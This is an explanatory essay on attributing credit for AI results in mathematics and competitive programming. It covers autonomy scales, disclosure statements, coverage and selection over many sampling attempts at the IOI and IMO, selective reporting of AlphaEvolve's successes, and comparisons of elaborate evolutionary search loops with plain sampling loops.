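New Scientist reported that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper by the same research group, which had already shown that these pieces of DNA take phage tails to spread. That would mean the system had been given much of the answer and needed to take only a short further step. Penadés agreed that the individual findings had already been published, but replied that they were scattered and that the system had put them together. The step had also not been obvious to the researchers, who had originally thought that the DNA could only use tails from phages infecting the same cell.

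Both points are reasonable, and they concern different parts of the work. People chose the question, supplied the background and had already done the experiments. The system combined the evidence and ranked the right hypothesis first. The researchers also knew that their question had an answer that fitted the background they provided. Someone working on an open question would not have that advantage, and would have to do the experiments before knowing which hypothesis to believe.

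### Autonomy levels and public lists

A full checklist is long, so researchers have proposed shorter labels. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng et al., 2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's mathematical agent Aletheia, suggests rating each result on two scales. One scale distinguishes mainly human work, collaboration between people and AI, and essentially autonomous work, and the other rates mathematical significance. Separate scales are sensible because a system can work alone on a trivial problem or play a small part in a major discovery.

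The autonomy rating still leaves out much of the set-up. The mathematician Shurui Liu writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that Aletheia produced a paper on eigenweights, which are quantities in arithmetic geometry, without human intervention. But *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that the research team had asked Aletheia to calculate them for all the classical groups, a family of symmetry groups. The claim of autonomy therefore covers the mathematics in the paper but not the choice of problem. When the team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, experts also judged whether the surviving answers were correct and new.

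Other scales use numbered levels, but the numbers do not match. Level 4 has a different meaning in each of these three:

| Scale | What AI does at level 4 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| *ZGCM-1* (2026), levels 1 to 5 | Plans, carries out and revises the work | Set the objectives and constraints |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, levels 0 to 5 | Forms smaller questions, runs experiments and reports conclusions | Choose the broad field |
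| *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), highest level 4 | Works on a research plan for hours or days | Supply the idea, check progress and change priorities |

A single level for a whole project can also hide large differences between its tasks. *ZGCM-1* describes the development of a language model for mathematics, and its contributors rated AI's autonomy separately for each task. They rated it at level 4 for running experiments and deploying the model, but at level 2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm.

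Public lists of solved problems have to make similar choices. In September 2026 the research organization Epoch AI changed how it assigns credit in its *open problems*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI. Previously, it marked a problem as solved by AI only if the AI worked completely autonomously, and otherwise as solved by humans. It then saw several cases in which people had actively directed an AI but would probably not have succeeded without it, and it now labels these "human + AI". For analyses that allow only two categories, Epoch AI suggests counting them as AI solutions, so a result previously credited to humans could now be credited to AI without any new information about who did what.

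Terence Tao's public wiki on AI contributions to Erdős problems has finer categories. It separates solutions that AI produced alone from those it produced with people, and both from literature searches and formalizations of known proofs. It also records whether someone later found an earlier solution. This matters because a problem listed as "open" may already have been solved without anyone noticing. Shurui Liu notes that Erdős problem 397, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro seemed to have solved, had been a question in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

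Counts from the wiki show what kinds of help AI gives, but they are not success rates. The total includes the nine solutions by Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent but not the 344 problems it failed to solve. The categories also don't show how much preparation a problem needed or which person supplied a decisive hint.

### Disclosure statements in papers

Authors can give more detail in a statement about how they used AI, but many do not include one. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked 152 new papers in two fields of mathematics during one week in September 2026. Of these, 85 had no statement about AI, 53 reported using it for the mathematics itself, 8 reported only other uses, such as editing, and 6 stated that the authors had used no AI. The 53 papers make up 35% of the sample, and De Bie thinks the true share is probably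 higher. The sample is too narrow to estimate the share for mathematics as a whole.

De Bie recommends that authors name the models they used, explain which sections or theorems the models helped with, and say whether the models explored ideas, wrote proofs or checked them. Authors should also disclose funding from AI companies and early access to models. Some authors refuse to name the model they used. Shurui Liu's notes include a fairly detailed declaration that separates the writing and the views from the tables, figures and language editing, but it refers only to "AI tools".

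Even a good contribution statement usually describes a whole paper rather than each step of each result. Tsoukalas and colleagues list who selected problems, who wrote formal statements and who checked solutions, but readers cannot tell from the list who found the numerical counterexample to problem 57. In October 2026 OpenAI credited 722 mathematical manuscripts to "OpenAI", with no individual names, although someone had to select the roughly 4,000 problems that its internal model attempted.

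Prompts are another common omission. The blog post *Even more on AI and math* describes two open problems that its author first posed in 2015. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made some progress for the author but solved neither. The author's colleague Ryan O'Donnell then obtained a solution to the first problem from the same model. A statement naming only the model would be the same for both attempts. O'Donnell may have written a better prompt or been luckier, and readers would need both sets of prompts and the number of tries to tell which.

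## Counting the attempts behind a result

A model that solves a problem on its first try has done more of the work than one that solves it once in 10,000 tries, even if the two solutions are identical. In the second case, something else had to find the one good answer among 9,999 bad ones. Anyone dividing the credit therefore needs to know how many attempts the system made and how it chose among them.

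### Coverage and selection

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt and makes N independent attempts. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A model with p = 0.001 looks hopeless if it gets only one try, but its coverage rises quickly:

| Attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|
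| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Coverage is of little use without a way to recognize the correct attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being correct, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, but an attempt picked at random still has only a 0.1% chance of being correct. The system needs a selector, such as a proof checker, a scoring program or a person. Picking one attempt out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, as much as a person supplies by naming the right approach out of 1,024. More generally, when a fraction p of attempts are correct, the selector has to supply about log₂(1/p) bits, which is 10 when p is 0.001 and one when p is 0.5. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) also separates the coverage that the proposer supplies from the further information needed to choose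 reliably among candidates, which can come from running tests or checking a proof.

The selector's 10 bits can be a small part of the total. A 100-character proof written in an alphabet of 30 symbols is one of 30^100 possible texts, so it amounts to about 491 bits if only one text will do. A model that writes it once in 1,000 attempts has supplied about 481 of them, while a program that types at random would need around 10^148 attempts with the same selector. This is a strong argument for crediting a model that usually fails. But many of the 481 bits are spelling, notation and routine steps, which Gowers's measure leaves out because any expert could supply them. If the baseline is an expert instead of a random typist, the selector's 10 bits could be most of what was hard to find.

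If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. Exact zeros are rare, because a language model usually gives even very strange texts some tiny probability, but p can still be too small for the available budget. With p at one in a billion, a million attempts give a coverage of only 0.1%. It is also hard to show that p is zero. A model with p = 0.001 will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a long run of failures may only mean that the experimenters stopped too early.

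Researchers usually estimate coverage by drawing n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and calculating how often a random group of k attempts would include at least one of them:

estimated coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One correct attempt out of 256, for example, gives an estimate of 6.25% for groups of 16. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which uses this estimator, recommends reporting results for several values of k up to 256, because training can raise a model's success on the first attempt while lowering its coverage over many. Two models can therefore change places in a ranking when the number of attempts changes.

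The formula also needs a separate p for each problem. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, and with that as p, the formula predicts a coverage of 99.5% after 50 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because the model never solves the second half however many attempts it gets.

Real problems vary more gradually than this, so coverage tends to keep rising, but slowly. The 2024 study *Large Language Monkeys* made this pattern well known. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that the study found coverage grew roughly as a power law in the number of samples, in mathematics, programming and formal proofs. The 2024 study also found that two common selectors stopped improving well below coverage: majority voting, which returns the model's most frequent answer, and a reward model,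 a second model trained to score answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting is limited because more samples can only establish which answer is most common, even if that answer is wrong.

Selection was still a bottleneck in September 2026, at least for small models. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested repeated sampling on hard geometry problems, with a trained verifier helping to choose the answer. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%, so selection missed nearly all of the newly found correct answers. Coverage is based only on final answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses.

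Attempts from a different model can help more than extra attempts from the same one. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, tested this with differently trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 30 olympiad problems, worth 210 points in all. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 135 points with 128 attempts per problem and 139 with 256. When they instead added 64 attempts from a version trained on example proofs, for about the same total computation, the score was 159. The second version had a reasonable chance on some problems where the first had almost none. Readers can therefore infer little about how widely a system searched from a large number of attempts unless they also know which models and prompts produced them.

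### o1-ioi and o3 at the informatics olympiad

The clearest case of selection deciding a result comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Each problem has several subtasks worth points, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Graders run the programs on hidden tests, and the best result on each subtask counts. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's account, compares its results with those of a later model, o3:

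| Model | Programs sampled per problem | Programs submitted per problem | How the programs were chosen | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 50 | At random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 50 | Hand-designed strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 10,000 | No choice needed | 362.14 |
| o3 | 1,024 | 50 | The 50 that used the most test-time compute | 395.64 |

o1-ioi officially scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. The gold medal threshold was about 360. The same model would have won gold with 10,000 submissions, which is effectively no limit. The two results differ only in how much the model could use the official grader, and with 10,000 submissions, selection depends entirely on the grader's hidden tests.

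In the hand-designed strategy, the researchers split each problem into its subtasks and had o1-ioi write candidate programs for each one. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and others to check that those inputs were valid. Software then ran the candidates on 256 inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, and submitted the best candidates in rotation, starting with the hardest subtasks. The researchers had tuned the penalties by simulating contests on problems from previous years.

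The selection strategy gained 57 points over random choice, while perfect selection would have gained 206. The other 149 points were for correct programs that the model had generated but the strategy failed to select. On CodeForces, a programming contest site, the much simpler method of discarding programs that failed the public example tests raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092. The full strategy added only another 122 points.

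OpenAI tested o3 on the same six problems after the contest. The model received each original problem statement without the division into subtasks, and the researchers chose which programs to submit only by computation, taking the 50 of 1,024 attempts that used the most. They conclude that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace strategies designed by people. In one example, o3 wrote a slow but simple program and checked its fast program against it, performing part of the old selection strategy's function within the attempt itself.

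The result supports giving o3 more credit than o1-ioi, but the team still drew 1,024 samples per problem. The final rule had to choose about one in 20 of them, worth 4.4 bits, compared with one in 200, or 7.6 bits, for o1-ioi. The paper reports a random choice of 50 for o1-ioi but not for o3, where it would help show how much the compute rule contributed. The saving in samples is also hard to state exactly, because OpenAI gives o1-ioi's figure as 10,000 per problem in one passage and 10,000 per subtask in another, and the second would make the total several times larger.

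Heavy sampling remained useful after o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Their method again generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits programs from each in turn. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports reaching the 2026 gold threshold with GPT-5.6 in a workflow that reviews and revises its solutions.

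### The mathematics olympiad of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, worth seven points each, and contestants have to write full proofs. In 2024 AlphaProof and another system together reached the silver-medal level using formal proofs. In July 2025 two systems that wrote proofs in ordinary language reached the gold-medal level, each solving the same five problems for 35 points.

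One was an experimental OpenAI model. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), two of its developers describe a general-purpose reasoning model that worked through two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. They had increased its thinking time from minutes to hours, which brought surprisingly large gains on their internal tests. Three former IMO medalists graded its proofs. The other system was Google's Gemini Deep Think, whose proofs were graded by the official IMO graders. According to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), it uses "parallel thinking", exploring several solutions at once and combining them before answering. Google also gave it a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach IMO problems.

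Neither account gives the number of parallel attempts or the total computation used. Each system submitted one solution per problem, but a single submission can be selected from thousands of attempts. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed the answers, not the system or process behind them.

Terence Tao warned at the time against comparing such results with each other or with those of human contestants when the conditions differ. He imagined a national team whose leader lets the six students work together, submits only the best of their solutions, and quietly withdraws if none is good enough. Students who would not ordinarily win a bronze medal might then reach gold. If each student has a 20% chance of solving a problem alone, the coverage formula gives a 1 − 0.8^6, or 74%, chance that at least one of the six solves it.

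Tests of publicly available models at least stated how many attempts they used. The evaluation project *MathArena* (2025) gave the 2025 problems to several models. For each answer, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human graders. MathArena repeated this four times, for a total of 128 solutions per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models first tested, with about 31% of the points, below the bronze level. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the procedure used 10 to 100 times as much computation as a single answer and, by MathArena's informal account, improved the results significantly. The public models' scores therefore also depended on multiple attempts, and the gap between their best score of 31% and the companies' 83% reflects unknown differences in attempts and selection as well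 as differences between the models.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) then showed that a different scaffold could close most of this gap. In their pipeline, a model writes a solution and improves it. The same model, given a different prompt, acts as a verifier and lists errors and gaps. The model revises the solution using this list, and the cycle repeats until the solution passes the check five times in a row or the pipeline ends the attempt. With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. Choosing the best of 32 solutions had earned them 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the points, respectively.

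No one retrained the models, so they could already produce every step of these proofs when prompted in the right way. The simple coverage formula does not apply to the pipeline, though, because each revision starts from an earlier attempt and a criticism of it. If the i-th attempt succeeds with probability pᵢ, given that the earlier ones failed, coverage becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

Useful criticism makes later attempts more likely to succeed, so 20 rounds of revision can achieve more than 20 fresh starts. Moshkov and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. With one version of Nemotron, a first round of 128 revisions raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 7 to 12. In a separate comparison, another 128 fresh attempts by the same version raised it only from 13 to 14. The second comparison used a looser acceptance rule, which left fewer problems without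 an accepted proof, so the two increases are not strictly comparable.

The researchers' own attempts count too. Epoch AI notes that the gold-level result with Gemini 2.5 Pro was not preregistered. A team that adjusts its prompts until a pipeline solves six known problems has also searched through several versions of that pipeline, and a reader who sees only the last version will overestimate how well it would do on new problems.

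Epoch AI considers reliability the two companies' main achievement in 2025. The five problems their systems solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, but both systems solved all five without a logical gap, with only one submission each. A system that can do this has a good way of choosing what to submit. If the model made that choice, it also deserves credit for the selection, however many attempts it discarded.

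### The mathematics olympiad of 2026

A year later, several AI systems had perfect scores. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. RedNote said the rules prohibited human intervention during the test. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das reported scores of 42, obtained outside the official process, for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI.

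A perfect score doesn't reveal how many proofs a system wrote to get it. NVIDIA disclosed much more about its own official entry, which scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold. The system began with 384 proof attempts per problem, divided among three versions of Nemotron and eight prompts that suggested different strategies. Two of the versions then judged each proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favourable. If it accepted none, it revised up to 16 of the best proofs, making 192 new attempts, and continued for as many as eight rounds. Moshkov and colleagues also report how many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, the system generated for each problem:

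| Problem | Points | Tokens generated before the submitted proof was ready | Tokens generated in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.57 million | 218 million |
| 2 | 7 | 227 million | 318 million |
| 3 | 1 | 106 million | 641 million |
| 4 | 7 | 20.4 million | 231 million |
| 5 | 7 | 36.4 million | 253 million |
| 6 | 1 | 312 million | 650 million |

The four complete solutions took 289 million tokens, an eighth of the 2.31 billion that the system generated during the contest. It used over half of the total on the two problems it failed to solve. Counting only the tokens used for the successful proofs would make the system look eight times as efficient as it was.

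The table also shows why a single figure such as "384 attempts" can mislead. Problem 2 needed about 40 times as many tokens as problem 1, so the first round was far more than problem 1 required but not enough for problem 2. The researchers let the search on problem 6 continue after the deadline. In the eighth round, after as many as 1,728 attempts in total, it produced a better proof, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7. The result on problem 3 did not improve.

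Stronger models needed less help from their scaffolds. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the 2026 problems, both in the coding agents sold by the models' developers and in AutoFyn, a scaffold that works in rounds and passes notes between them. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both, so AutoFyn could not improve its score. The weaker models all scored higher in AutoFyn than in their developers' agents, but none solved problem 3 in any of their 18 runs. Extra rounds helped when a model was already close to a solution. On problem 3, the weaker models' chance of success was apparently too low for the available budget, though 18 runs are too few to show that it was zero.

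Informal tests can combine several attempts into one score, which hides how many were made. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, from Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reports scores for several models on the 2026 problems. Cline's testers ran each model several times and kept the best score on each problem, but listed only the price of the best run. This method can raise scores a lot. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the six problems in any run. It solves three on average in one run, but taking the best of four runs on each problem raises the average to about 5.6. Cline states its method openly, so readers can allow for this, but a headline with only the medal and the price would suggest that a single cheap run had won gold.

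### Attempts per problem and problems attempted

The number of attempts per problem is different from the number of problems attempted. Making 1,000 attempts at one problem raises the chance of solving that problem, while making one attempt at each of 1,000 problems raises the chance of solving at least one, without anyone choosing in advance which it will be. A system with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems has a 63% chance of solving at least one, but it would almost certainly fail on any particular problem chosen beforehand.

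Some teams publish the number of problems attempted. The figures for Aletheia and for OpenAI's internal model come from Shurui Liu's notes. First Proof was a set of ten lemmas that 11 mathematicians took from their current research and released as a test in February 2026.

| System and problem set | Problems attempted | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 4 open problems, autonomously | 0.6% |
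| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's internal model, First Proof | 10 | about 5 | about 50% |
| Aletheia, First Proof | 10 | 6, according to most assessors | 60% |

Aletheia's success rate is about 100 times higher on First Proof than on the Erdős problems, probably mostly because the problems differ. Researchers picked the First Proof lemmas as steps in work they were already doing, while the Erdős list contains questions that have been open for decades. A success rate therefore depends on the problems as well as the system. For the same reason, readers can't infer much about the model's ability from the roughly 4,000 problems behind OpenAI's October 2026 release without knowing how hard they were.

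These shares also leave out the number of attempts per problem. Two systems can each solve nine of 353 problems, one with a single attempt at each problem and the other with 10,000. The number of attempts affects what a reader should expect if the system is given another problem, though not whether the nine proofs are correct.

### The unreported AlphaEvolve problems

When a team publishes only its successes, readers cannot calculate a success rate. Google DeepMind's first account of AlphaEvolve, in May 2025, described tests on "over 50" mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve did at least as well as the best known solution on 75% of them and improved on it for 20%. But Davis found that the team had published statements of only the 13 problems where AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution. The team said it left out the problems where AlphaEvolve only matched it "to avoid clutter".

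The published list contains only AlphaEvolve's 13 successes. If those are 20% of the total, AlphaEvolve attempted about 65 problems and failed to improve on the best known solution for about 52, including about 16 where it did worse. The 13 discoveries are still valid, but someone deciding whether to try AlphaEvolve on a new problem should expect an improvement about one time in five, if the problem resembles the others.

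That figure may still be too low as a measure of ability. Davis points out that some of the known solutions may already be the best possible. If that were true of 25 of the 65 problems, AlphaEvolve would have improved 13 of the 40 that could be improved, or about a third. Nobody knows the real number, but with the full list, experts could at least judge which records were likely to be beatable.

A single entry on the list can cover several attempts. One of the 13 was the kissing problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592 and the best proved upper limit is 868. Davis asks whether the team tried only 11 dimensions, where the gap is especially large, or others as well. If a system had a 5% chance of beating the record in each of 20 dimensions,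 it would beat at least one of them 64% of the time. Someone who read only about the successful dimension might think the system was reliable.

Davis asked for the full list in June 2025. Georgiev and colleagues' study of 67 problems followed in November and included the failures, so readers could finally compare AlphaEvolve's successes with its failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of the problems and improved on it for several.

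## Replacing the search loop with a simpler one

A plain search loop sends the model the same request thousands of times and keeps the best answer. A more elaborate loop evolves a population of candidates, as AlphaEvolve does, and sometimes rewrites its own prompts. To measure what the elaborate loop adds, experimenters can replace it with a plain one while keeping the model, prompt, verifier and budget fixed. If the results barely change, most of the credit belongs to the parts that both versions share.

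Even a plain loop generates many candidates and relies on the verifier to choose among them, so this test does not show what would happen without any search.

Keeping the budget fixed is hard because a candidate from an elaborate loop usually takes more tokens to produce. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary systems. One proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while one independent answer to the original prompt used between 4,000 and 6,000. The evolutionary prompts were longer because they contained the program that the model had to edit, along with earlier programs, and both grew during the run. On average, a proposal used as many tokens as 5.7 independent samples. Experiments that compare equal numbers of candidates therefore give independent sampling only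 about a sixth as many tokens.

By the coverage formula, if success is rare, six samples are about six times as likely as one to include a success. A proposal that costs six times as much is therefore worth its price only if it is about six times as likely to succeed.

### Two plain loops against ShinkaEvolve

Outsiders cannot run this test on AlphaEvolve because Google has not released its code. They use open systems that work on the same principle. One is ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI designed to need few samples. It keeps separate populations of programs, selects parents by a complex rule, and rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones.

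*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling prompts the model for a complete program up to 2,000 times, always with the same prompt, and keeps the best. Sequential conditioned sampling generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. After ten generations it starts again from scratch. Programs with better scores are no more likely to be picked, so the method lacks the selection step that normally defines evolution.

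The researchers ran all three methods on nine of the mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper, with the same short prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. The plain methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve used that model and two cheaper ones from the same family. AlphaEvolve's published results are in the table for reference.

| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
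|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
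| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Both counts include two problems on which all three methods reached the same value, so those two don't show which loop is better. On the other seven, sequential conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling won on two and lost on five. The results support the claim that a very simple loop can do about as well as ShinkaEvolve at this budget, but the support is weaker for independent sampling, which has no memory.

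Even these counts are uncertain because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show that single runs can mislead. They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between computing centres, EvoX had the worst average result of the three systems, but its best run beat the best runs of the other two. A second ShinkaEvolve run could have changed several of the seven comparisons, in either direction.

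On the kissing number problem, both plain methods scored 438 and ShinkaEvolve scored 402, all far short of the earlier record of 592. AlphaEvolve reached 593 with a more powerful loop, but it also had an unknown and probably much larger budget, and Gideoni and colleagues think its set-up included more expert knowledge. This comparison can't separate the effects of the loop, the budget and the expert knowledge.

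The plain methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten difficult programming problems, with 50 programs each, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine learning competitions, sequential conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, but independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. The model's first programs almost always crashed, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model debugged each program until it ran. The plain methods therefore needed some feedback, but they didn't need most of AIDE's other machinery.

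### The effect of the prompt and the formulation

Gideoni and colleagues also kept the loop fixed and changed the prompt that people supplied. ShinkaEvolve comes with an expert prompt for circle packing. It includes the best known sum of radii and advice to vary the circle sizes, put larger circles near the centre, and use a standard optimization routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the task.

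Six runs are too few to establish the size of this effect. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs happened to succeed, there would still be a 20% chance that all three runs with the expert prompt were among them. But the experiment does show how a researcher could mistake the effect of a prompt for an advantage of the loop, by comparing one system with its expert prompt and another without.

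Giving every system the same expert prompt may not be fair. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential conditioned sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect the prompt was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make, which other methods may not make. But when the researchers supplied an exact routine for calculating the largest possible radii, independent sampling found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve with 1,000 samples.

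The formulation had an even clearer effect on the uncertainty inequality. This problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves. Each must stop taking negative values beyond some distance from zero, and the problem is to find how small those distances can be. Every suitable function gives an upper bound on a certain constant, and smaller bounds are better. Mathematicians had built such functions as sums of four polynomials with adjustable weights, and AlphaEvolve used the same formulation. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors.

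With the old formulation, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods improved the limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With the new one, ShinkaEvolve and both plain methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Changing the formulation therefore improved the limit about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had, whichever of the three methods was used. The credit for that further gain belongs mainly to the people who changed the formulation.

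The researchers then made some problems harder by restricting the candidates. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods ended at a sum of 2.514. When functions for the Erdős overlap problem could have only ten steps, all three ended at 0.3824. These experiments suggest that on such problems even a plain loop gets close to the best result the formulation allows. The kissing number problem is an exception, at least on a $20 budget.

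### Four agents on nine Erdős problems

Proof search is a harder test for a plain loop, because a proof checker gives no partial score. Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of their agent, called AlphaProof Nexus, in order to separate two additions to a basic design:

| Agent | Can ask AlphaProof to prove smaller steps | Shares and ranks partial proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
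| C | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes |

Agent A is a group of workers that share nothing with each other. In each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, and Lean checks the file after every edit and returns any error messages to the model. If a session ends before the proof is complete, the model adds a note about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. All the workers stop as soon as one has a complete proof.

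Agents C and D add an evolutionary loop with a shared database of partial proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is complete but cannot rank unfinished ones, so the researchers used a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to compare them for clarity, plausibility and originality. They then turned its judgments into chess-style ratings. The loop builds mostly on highly rated proofs but also tries some it has rarely used.

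The researchers chose agent D for their main run because, when they were planning it, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. D solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems. The researchers then tried the other agents on those nine, and agent A solved all of them.

The elaborate agent, D, was still two to five times cheaper than A and B on two hard problems, numbers 125 and 138. On the others, it was about half as cost-efficient. These figures leave out AlphaProof's computation, which cost about $60 per problem, but adding it does not change the conclusions. The costs for C and D are also less certain than those for A and B, because each attempt by C or D used ten workers and the researchers could afford only ten attempts per problem.

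Testing only the problems that D had solved creates a selection effect that favors D. Suppose two agents can each solve ten of the 353 problems, with five in common. If researchers test the second agent only on the first agent's ten, it will solve five and seem half as good. Testing the first agent only on the second agent's ten would reverse the result. The comparison excluded any problem that A could solve and D could not, so A could at best tie with D.

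A's perfect score is impressive given this disadvantage, but it doesn't show that A would have solved exactly nine of the 353 problems. A might have solved others, or missed some of the nine in a single search with a limited budget. The researchers made 100 single-worker attempts at each of the nine, already knowing that a proof could be found. Nobody measured what A would have spent on the 344 problems that D failed to solve.

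Other changes mattered much more than the choice of loop. Agent A solved none of the nine problems when the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller models, and AlphaProof alone also solved none. The researchers did not report trying the smaller models in agent D, whose more elaborate loop might have solved some of the problems with them. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute A's success to better language models and to Lean's error messages, and expect D's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

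### A minimal agent on 492 conjectures

The same research group had also run agent D on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database where contributors often record patterns they cannot prove. Agent D proved 44 of them (9%). In August 2026, *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose models on the same formal statements with a much simpler scaffold.

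In this scaffold, the model can type commands, edit files, check its remaining budget, and use Lean and ordinary mathematical software. The scaffold has no population, ratings or specialized prover. The model continues until it proves or disproves the conjecture or reaches a limit, usually $50 of spending.

| System | Main model | Conjectures resolved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, agent D | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% |
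| Minimal tool loop | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| Minimal tool loop | GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Minimal tool loop | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |

The minimal loop cost an average of between $6 and $10 per resolved conjecture. The Nexus researchers estimated their own cost at about $10. Adamczewski concludes that it may be better to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to use them than to prescribe its method in detail.

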